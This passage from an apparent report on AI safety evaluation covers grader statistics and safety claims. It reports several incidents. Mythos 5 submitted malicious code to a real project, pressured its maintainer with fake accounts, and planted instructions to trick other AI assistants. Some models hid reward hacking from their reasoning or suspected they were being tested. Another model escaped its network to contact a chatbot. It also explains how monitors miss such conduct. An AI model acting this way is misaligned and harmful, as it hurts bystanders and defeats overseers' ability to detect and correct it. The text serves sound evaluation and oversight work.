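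In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated what happens when a grader's J differs between two models but the same correction is applied to both. One model was 5 percentage points more accurate than the other. Fiedler first held the grader's J on the weaker model at 0.3 and raised its J on the stronger one. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its 95% intervals contained the truth less often. In a second set of simulations, the gap in J was only 0.05, but the intervals still missed the truth too often, even at moderate values of J. PPI++ with separate labels for each model produced intervals that contained the truth close to 95% of the time throughout.

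Fiedler then used exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to say whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
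|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error much larger. With Mistral Large as the grader, the corrected 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen was far better.

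The estimate was wrong because Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's. It rejected 30.1% of Gemma's answers overall. The correction used Qwen's error rates, so it subtracted only 1.2 percentage points for false alarms and then divided by J, which was only 0.383. This put the share of wrong answers at (0.301 − 0.012)/0.383, or about 75%, when the true share was 23%. The labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, so some of the rejections counted as false alarms may have been fair criticisms of Gemma's reasoning.

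Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so the formula magnified every error about elevenfold. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the two models before sharing error rates. On biology the difference was clear, at −0.29 with a 95% interval from −0.46 to −0.13. But the check can miss a smaller difference that still matters. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model. The shared correction nevertheless put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero. The check also requires labels for both models, which removes much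 of the saving from sharing.

### Why a grader saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model, any correction of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This holds however many transcripts the grader scores.

The theorem compares the model's score, such as the share of its answers that are safe, with the grader's agreement, which is the share of the grader's verdicts that match the human labels. The limit applies if agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score. The theorem also assumes that every label and verdict is a yes or a no, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased.

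The condition is easy to meet in safety tests. The grader in the running example judges 96.9% of transcripts correctly, but the model behaves well in 99.4% of them. The grader is less accurate than the model in the sense that it is wrong more often than the model breaks the rule. The same will be true of almost any grader when the model seldom misbehaves.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that no unbiased method has lower variance than PPI++. The Cramér–Rao bound gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have with given data. Dorner and colleagues calculated this bound for a set of human labels plus any number of extra verdicts, and it equals the variance of PPI++. With unlimited verdicts, the share of human labels saved is ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels.

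The second part shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the theorem's condition. Dorner and colleagues wrote ρ² as a formula in the model's score, the grader's agreement and the share of violations that the grader catches, then checked every point where it could be largest. To illustrate the extreme case, suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation, and the grader is wrong about 100 transcripts, the fewest that the condition allows. The grader is most useful if it catches every violation and all its errors are false alarms. It then flags 200 transcripts, half of which contain a violation. In this case ρ² is 0.495, and it gets closer to one half as violations become rarer.

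Measured savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for various pairs of grader and evaluated model on three benchmarks:

- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it exceeded half only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.
- On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, it came close to half for some models but never reached it.
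- On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it stayed below half even when the strongest model graded the weakest.

Previous studies of PPI had seldom found that it was worth more than 50% extra labels, which corresponds to saving a third of them.

The limit is much lower if the evaluated model correctly answers every question the grader would, plus some the grader would get wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that on questions with two possible answers, a grader that marks such a model against its own answers saves at most a ninth of the human labels.

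The limit rises if the grader is more accurate than the model. A grader that makes a tenth as many errors as the model could in principle reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 20. If the model breaks the rule in 0.6% of transcripts, such a grader could misjudge no more than 0.06% of them. This accuracy is most plausible where checking the work is much easier than doing it, as when a grader can run software tests on a patch.

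Other methods avoid the limit by dropping one of its assumptions. Shen and colleagues accept some bias. Reusing error rates from another model requires no new labels, but it assumes that the grader's errors stay the same. Fiedler's biology questions show what can happen when they change.

A safer option is to label a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. In the running example, flagged transcripts make up 3.5% of the total. If people use 30% of their labels on them, and the analyst weights the two groups by their true shares, each label gives as much precision as about 3.4 random ones. With random labelling, the same grader reduces the number of labels needed by only 12%. Dividing the labels between the groups requires a rough idea of how common violations are in each, but a poor guess only reduces precision and doesn't bias the result. Dobi and colleagues use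 a similar idea to draw their daily sample at Pinterest. Content that a separate model rates as risky is more likely to enter the sample, and is given less weight in the estimate to compensate.

### Unfamiliar violations and unreliable labels

A labelled set measures a grader's sensitivity only to the kinds of violation it contains. Suppose the violations in the set are all leaked passwords and deleted files, and a new model starts to mislead users subtly in 1% of its transcripts. If the grader flags only 5% of those transcripts, the overall flag rate rises by 0.02 percentage points, because the grader would have flagged 3% of them anyway. The true violation rate has risen from 0.6% to 1.6%, but the corrected rate barely changes because the formula still uses a sensitivity of 85%, which is correct only for leaked passwords and deleted files.

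The problem also arises when researchers apply known error rates to a new kind of material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its grader's error rates on pairs that involved AI reviewers, then used the same rates for pairs of human reviewers. The study describes this extension as plausible but untested.

Labelling a fresh random sample from the new model would reveal the change if the violations were common enough. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of the misleading transcripts. If only one transcript in 10,000 were misleading, the sample would probably include none, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate.

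People must also be able to recognise a violation when they read it. Suppose the human labellers catch every real violation but wrongly label 1% of compliant transcripts as violations. In the running example, they would label about 159 of the 10,000 transcripts as violations, of which 99 are compliant. The grader flags few of those 99, so its measured sensitivity falls from 85% to 34%. The labellers' errors alone raise the corrected rate from 0.6% to 1.6%.

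*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to remove this distortion if the labellers' own error rates are known. The method assumes that human and grader errors are independent among transcripts with the same true label. This assumption is doubtful when the same transcripts are difficult for both. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, labellers saw the grader's verdict before giving their own, which makes the assumption even more doubtful.

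Experts disagree about the right label for some questions. OpenAI asked clinicians whether a model's replies to people in distress were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A majority vote would give each reply a single label, but that label could still be wrong.

Human labelers may all miss some violations, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a subtly harmful business plan. They would label the plan compliant, so a grader that correctly flagged it would have a lower measured specificity. Lee and colleagues define the true rate as the rate that human judges would report, so their correction cannot reveal harm that those judges overlook. Collecting more labels from the same people would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

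## Model graders in developers' and institutes' safety assessments

Human labels can correct a grader's flag rate, but there are almost no labelled examples of the harms that worry developers most, such as a model secretly working against its developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore argues from several kinds of evidence. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July 2026.

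One of the report's eight main claims is that severe misalignment across a model's whole conduct is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The claim rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which relies heavily on model graders. Anthropic also relies on safeguards, including an automated monitor that later reads transcripts of employees' use of the models. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

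Anthropic also argues that its training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the grounds

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

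This last doubt matters most for graders. Suppose an assessment returns "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. That verdict may well be true, but it is weak evidence, because someone who starts out thinking low and high risk equally likely should be only 54% confident that the risk is low after reading it.

METR's reason for agreeing may also not apply to later models. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims, but its successors may be able to carry one out.

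The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Examples that appear only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In May, METR (2026) had similarly agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. That report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

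Anthropic gave METR more access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), sharing extensive non-public data, but the two still disagreed. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

There is no agreed method for settling such disputes. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

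### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

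In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The first warning came from the institute's security team, not from a model reading transcripts. The team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains.

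Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas" and reasoned that they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. Long tasks overflow a model's context window, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then did one of two things:

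- They let the model carry on with the task, with another model simulating the results of its actions.
- They asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

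A grader that scored only the answers to the questions could grade every answer correctly and still give a false picture of the model, because a model that can recognise the harm when questioned may not act on that knowledge during a long task.

Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

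Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because it was trying to finish its task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. Mythos 5 gave more such arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The team saw no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. But they already knew the maintainer was real, so they may have been quicker to spot flaws in arguments for the wrong answer.

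Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A grader might not label it dishonest if its rubric counts only statements that the speaker believes to be false, because Mythos 5 may have convinced itself that what it said was true.

### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

The AISI team also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how widespread the behaviour was. In each one, a model had a hacking challenge with a stated target and a history of failed attempts, and the team recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

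| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
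| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the last column suggests they got it for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked difficult, it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. A grader that records only the outcome can't detect this difference.

Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results, and it was also one of the models tested. Classification errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 60% and 1%. The smallest figures are less reliable. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% is one run in 300, so a single false positive would account for it.

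Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises such a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests and attacks in a share a of the others, the grader sees an attack rate of

(1 − r) · a

For Mythos 5, a recognition rate (r) of 2% and a measured attack rate of 60% imply that the model attacks in about 61% of the tests it does not recognise (a). Suppose a newer model's measured rate is 1%. It may have improved, with a at 1% and r close to zero, or a may still be 61%, with the model recognising 98.4% of the tests. The grader's 1% is correct in both cases. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model would attack in 1% of such situations in the first case and 61% in the second.

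Looking only at runs where the model doesn't mention a test is of limited help, because the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. These runs may also differ from the others in other ways, for instance by being less realistic or less tempting.

A model that thinks its *target* is simulated may instead attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, so the test may overstate how often it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its measured rate of 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that its attacks still broke its instructions.

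They recommend counting bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when real people were involved, and OpenAI has found its models reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as one between improved training and awareness of being evaluated. AISI's report is more cautious, saying that the evidence can't confidently separate the two explanations and not attributing the whole improvement to awareness of being evaluated. On these results AISI is right, because either explanation would produce a lower attack rate.

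### Graders that read a model's reasoning

The AISI investigation depended on the models' written reasoning, which many monitors also read. But that reasoning can stop being informative if training rewards or penalizes what it says. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

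Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

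If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, a grader that catches every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would flag 888 at the start and about 801 at the end. Its flags would fall by 10% while the shortcuts rose by 26%. Correcting for the grader's original sensitivity of 88.8% wouldn't help, because it would give an estimate of about 900 shortcuts at the end instead of 1,260.

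The model was penalised for mentioning the shortcut, so it could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still use a grader to read the reasoning, but should keep the grader's verdicts out of the reward and measure the grader's sensitivity again after each training run. Measuring sensitivity requires a way to find shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, such as checking the solutions.

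Leaving the reasoning unpenalised isn't enough, though. Mythos 5 wrote at length about its targets, but much of this was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, on what they say is indirect evidence, that training which rewards finished tasks can favour convenient conclusions whether or not anyone grades the reasoning. They also found that models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the models attacked, so a monitor that relies on an admission of harm would miss many attacks.

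Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own monitor. It concluded that the monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made them look justified. Catching such a case requires evidence from outside the transcript, such as a log showing that the agent had connected to the real internet, which would contradict the claim that everything was simulated.

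### Tools that read internal activity

A grader that reads only a model's text cannot detect a suspicion the model never writes down, but tools that examine the model's internal activity may. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that such tools found Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing but did not say so in its reasoning.

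But the 29% is itself a flag rate. If the tool had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%, the corrected figure would be about 7%. Those error rates are hard to measure because people can't tell what a model suspects by reading its transcript. Researchers can create some cases with known answers, for instance by telling the model it is being tested, but a suspicion that arises on its own may look different inside the network.

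In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### From incidents to rates

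The July incident disproves the claim that Mythos 5 never attacks bystanders, but it doesn't show how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

The figures for Mythos 5 vary widely because they come from different situations, and each counts something slightly different. The model went beyond the exercise in 21% of the original runs, tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated scenarios, and continued the attack in every run that resumed from the edited summary with 16 clarifications. If the 43 original runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 21% figure would be about 11% to 35%. That interval would apply only to hacking exercises of that kind with the safeguards off, not to ordinary customer requests such as fixing a spreadsheet.

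To estimate how often something happens, a developer has to search a defined set of sessions and know how many cases the search would miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard this is. The company first used an AI agent to find hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. But the agent had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. People discovered these transcripts only while gathering material for METR.

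Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but four known incidents are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, even though the search found them all. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and the 95% lower limit on sensitivity is about 47%. That limit also assumes that the known incidents are typical. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search. A different kind of incident could be harder for Claude to recognise.

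## How to state a bounded claim

Anthropic's search of its transcripts is strong evidence that Claude broke into real systems at least four times, but much weaker evidence that it did so only four times.

Evidence about a model's conduct can support four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The model broke the rule | One violation that somebody has verified | Evidence that the record is wrong or that the rule permitted the act |
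| The violation rate on a named population is below a stated bound | A random sample from that population and a lower limit on the grader's sensitivity | A biased sample, a less sensitive grader than the developer assumed, or a change in the model or its use |
| Every system in a restricted class follows the rule | A proof, and a check that the system belongs to the class | An error in the proof or the check, or one member that breaks the rule |
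| No conclusion | An explanation of which possibilities the evidence can't tell apart | New evidence that can tell them apart |

A grader's flag counts as a verified violation only after someone has confirmed it by comparing the transcript with evidence that doesn't come from the grader, such as a server log showing that a folder was deleted. The claim then remains true of that version of the model, even if the developer later trains the fault away. The retrained model is a new version, and claims about it need new evidence.

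A single violation disproves a claim that a model never misbehaves, but it seldom disproves a claim about how often the model misbehaves. If a developer claims a rate below 0.06% and customers run two million sessions, hundreds of bad transcripts could come to light without contradicting the claim. A critic who publishes one of them shows only that the model can misbehave, which the developer had already conceded.

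A proof about a class of systems fails if the checker has a bug, as the eBPF proof checker did. It also doesn't help if the proven property isn't the one readers have in mind.

Developers rarely publish "no conclusion", though it is often the right result. In Fiedler's biology test, the 95% interval for Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers ran from −0.056 to 0.247. The interval includes zero, so the data couldn't rule out that the grader's verdicts carried no information, yet the correction formula still produced a number. When the grader's results are inconclusive, other evidence may still support a conclusion. For example, METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their capabilities were limited.

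### The parts of a rate claim

Cotra complains that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. "Our grader found the model safe" has the same problem. To make it checkable, a developer has to fill in nine parts. The right-hand column does this for an imaginary coding agent.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property, in operational terms | Deletes or overwrites a file outside the project folder without the user's approval |
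| Model version and scaffold | Version 4.1, in the company's coding tool, with file access and no internet access |
| Input population | Paying customers' sessions in October 2026 |
| Grader and prompt | A named version of another company's model, with its full prompt and its threshold for a flag |
| Grader's error rates and their source | It flagged 20 of 30 violations that people had found in version 4.0's sessions |
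| Sample size and result | 10,000 sessions picked at random, one per customer, with no flags |
| Confidence | At least 90% |
| Effort spent searching for failures | Two testers spent 80 hours trying to provoke such a deletion and didn't succeed |
| Events that void the claim | New weights, tools or grader prompt, a new type of customer, or evidence that the grader misses a kind of violation the 30 didn't include |

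An operational property is one that two people could apply to the same transcript and usually reach the same label. "Safe" isn't one.

The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. It belongs in the claim because the same weights can behave very differently with a different scaffold. Instructions matter too, as GPT-6 Astra's hacking exercises showed.

The results of the testers' 80 hours don't belong in the sample of 10,000, because testers choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble, and so their results don't estimate a rate for ordinary customers. The effort still matters to readers, because "nobody has made it fail" means little if nobody has tried.

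Publishing the grader's prompt lets outsiders repeat the grading. Even careful investigators don't always publish it. Cotra writes that METR's report on OpenAI's July 2026 security incident included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Cotra wants readers to see enough evidence to form their own view instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement.

### Rewriting "our grader found the model safe"

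The figures in the table lead to a bound in six steps:

1. Let θ be the violation rate and r the grader's sensitivity. A random session draws a flag with probability at least θ · r. False alarms can only raise this probability, so the calculation doesn't need the specificity.
2. By the rule of three, no flags in 10,000 sessions means that θ · r is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence.
3. If r were 50% or less, the grader would flag 20 or more of 30 violations less than 5% of the time. So r is above 50%, also with 95% confidence.
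4. If both statements are true, θ is below 0.03% / 0.5 = 0.06%.
5. Each statement has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. The joint confidence is therefore at least 90%.
6. In 2 million similar sessions, a rate of 0.06% gives 2,000,000 × 0.0006 = 1,200 violations.

The developer can now replace "our grader found the model safe" with this:

> In customer sessions like those of October 2026, version 4.1 deletes or overwrites files outside the project folder without approval in at most about 0.06% of sessions, with at least 90% confidence. This assumes that the grader catches version 4.1's violations at least as often as it caught version 4.0's. The bound doesn't cover violations made to look compliant. In 2 million such sessions, it allows up to about 1,200 sessions with violations.

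The new wording sounds much worse than "safe", although the evidence is the same. A perfect grader would halve the bound to 600 violations. If the grader's sensitivity stayed at 50%, the developer would need 12 million clean sessions to lower the bound to one violation in 2 million sessions, which is six times the number of sessions it wants the claim to cover.

A developer who wants 95% joint confidence can allow each statement a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. The limit on θ · r then rises to 0.037%, the lower limit on sensitivity falls to 47%, and the bound becomes 0.078%, or about 1,560 violations.

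Suppose the grader had flagged 12 sessions, and people who read all 12 found only false alarms. The developer would do the same calculation with confirmed violations instead of flags. The result would then depend on those people recognising violations. If they had confirmed one violation, the bound would rise to about 0.095%. If nobody reads the flags, the developer needs the Rogan–Gladen correction and a good estimate of specificity.

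The calculation can't cover violations disguised as compliant behaviour, because people found all 30 of the labelled violations and would have missed any disguised well enough to fool them. Suppose version 4.1 sometimes deletes a file and falsely reports that the user had approved. If half of its violations are like this and the grader catches none of them, the lower limit on overall sensitivity drops to 25%, and the bound doubles to 0.12%. If all of them are like this, 10,000 sessions without a flag put no limit on the violation rate. A record of approvals that the agent can't edit would help detect these violations, but more transcripts of the same kind wouldn't.

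### A checklist for the statistics

Fiedler ends his May 2026 paper with seven recommendations for anyone who reports results from a model grader:

1. Say what quantity the figure estimates and whether it is raw or corrected. If it is corrected, name the method.
2. Say whether the claim is about one model or a comparison between models, since a comparison needs more labels and more checks.
3. Say how many labelled cases there are and whether they come from the evaluated model. Sharing labels between models needs a justification.
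4. Give confidence intervals, and say which sources of randomness they cover.
5. Report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, also report the difference in J between the models, with its interval.
7. If these figures look bad, weaken the claim.

The third item exposes the weakest part of the coding-agent example. All 30 labelled violations came from version 4.0, so the developer is sharing labels between two models. Only evidence that version 4.1's violations are no harder to spot would justify this. The earlier tests of graders on code patches suggest the opposite, since graders accepted stronger agents' failures more often. The fourth item exposes a smaller gap, because the 90% figure accounts for random variation in sampling the 10,000 sessions and the 30 violations, but not for the chance that the grader would give different verdicts if run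 again.

The seventh item is meant to stop a developer from computing several corrections and publishing the most flattering one. On the biology questions, the correction methods gave different answers even about which model was better. Fiedler advises choosing a method for its robustness and then claiming less. He also treats a good J as the absence of a warning, not as a reason to trust the result.

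Anyone who uses the checklist for safety should check which answers "sensitivity" refers to. In Fiedler's paper, it is the share of *correct* answers that the grader accepts, which is called specificity here. Swapping the two leaves J unchanged but changes the bound. If the coding agent's grader had a specificity of 97% and the developer mistakenly divided by that instead of the sensitivity, the bound would be 0.031% instead of 0.06%.

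The checklist covers estimating a model's accuracy from a grader's verdicts, so it leaves out the scaffold, the search for failures and the events that void a claim. A developer could follow all seven items and still publish a figure that stops being true once the product gains internet access.

### Requiring something the system does

Sometimes the developer can also choose the requirement. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something the system visibly does, because a finite record can confirm it, and to avoid "never" and "always eventually". In one of his examples, a program has to publish a signed attestation (a statement such as "the user approved this change") before acting. Once the log shows the attestation with no action before it, the program has met the requirement, and nothing it does later can change that.

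Small changes in wording can undo this:

- "Logs an attestation before its first action on this task" is confirmable.
- "Doesn't act on this task without logging an attestation first" isn't, because a system that has done nothing so far also complies.
- "Logs an attestation before every action" isn't either, because a finite record can't cover every action.

The confirmable version always protects less than the rule that people wanted:

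| What people want | What a record can confirm | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| It never deletes files without approval | It logged the user's approval before its first deletion in this session | Later deletions, and approval that it got by describing the deletion wrongly |
| It never misreports test results | It attached the test program's own log to this report | False statements elsewhere in the report, and tests too weak to find the bug |
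| It never sends out confidential data | It submitted this message for review before sending it | Data that the reviewer doesn't recognise as confidential, and other ways of sending it |

An agent could log a genuine approval to delete temporary files, then delete the user's tax records, and still fully meet the requirement. If the agent can write to the log, the entry may be fake.

Pérez-Acle gives two other options for a rule that has to include "never". The gatekeeper can use a separator and refuse some harmless programs, or it can control the system while it runs. For file deletion, the second option is easy to combine with attestations, because the file system can refuse any deletion without a valid approval for that file. This covers every deletion, including later ones, as long as the agent has no other way to delete. A valid approval still can't show whether the user understood what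 they were approving.

### Joining claims in a safety case

A decision to release a model depends on many claims at once. Engineers in other industries combine such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. A rate claim supplies evidence and part of the scope, but someone still has to argue that 1,200 deletions are few enough to meet the objectives.

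People easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for supporting the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence. An argument would have to explain why failing a set of hacking tests shows that a model lacks the ability, when it might have lacked the right tools or failed on purpose. "No risk" is also a stronger claim than any set of tests could support.

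In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the safeguards that such a case could cover: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own alignment once staff or customers use it. A safety review must assess the model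 and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

When a safety case needs every one of several claims like these to be true, their chances of error add up. Five claims with 95% confidence each give a joint confidence of at least 75%, so a developer who wants 95% overall needs 99% for each.

If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent harm, harm occurs only when all three fail together. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, that happens once in a million times. If their failures aren't independent, it could happen up to 1% of the time, because whatever defeats one safeguard may defeat them all. For example, when a model's alignment fails and it convinces itself that its actions are justified, the same reasoning may convince a monitor that reads it. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how the safeguards fail together, which testing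 each one separately can't provide.

A bounded claim can also leave out part of the time that matters. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that claim doesn't cover the time before the order. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network's address system to put questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically when the monitor detects internet access, which removes the wait for a person. To claim that no model can stay online for more than, say, 20 minutes, the company would also need bounds on how long detection takes and how often it fails, and one detection within 15 minutes doesn't provide either.

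Feakins and colleagues wrote before OpenAI published these documents, but their main criticism of safety cases for AI applies to any developer. They argue that most of these cases justify a finished model by reporting that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. OpenAI's proposal answers part of this criticism because it applies during training. Feakins and colleagues also expect developers to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system, which fits the practice of listing events that void a claim.

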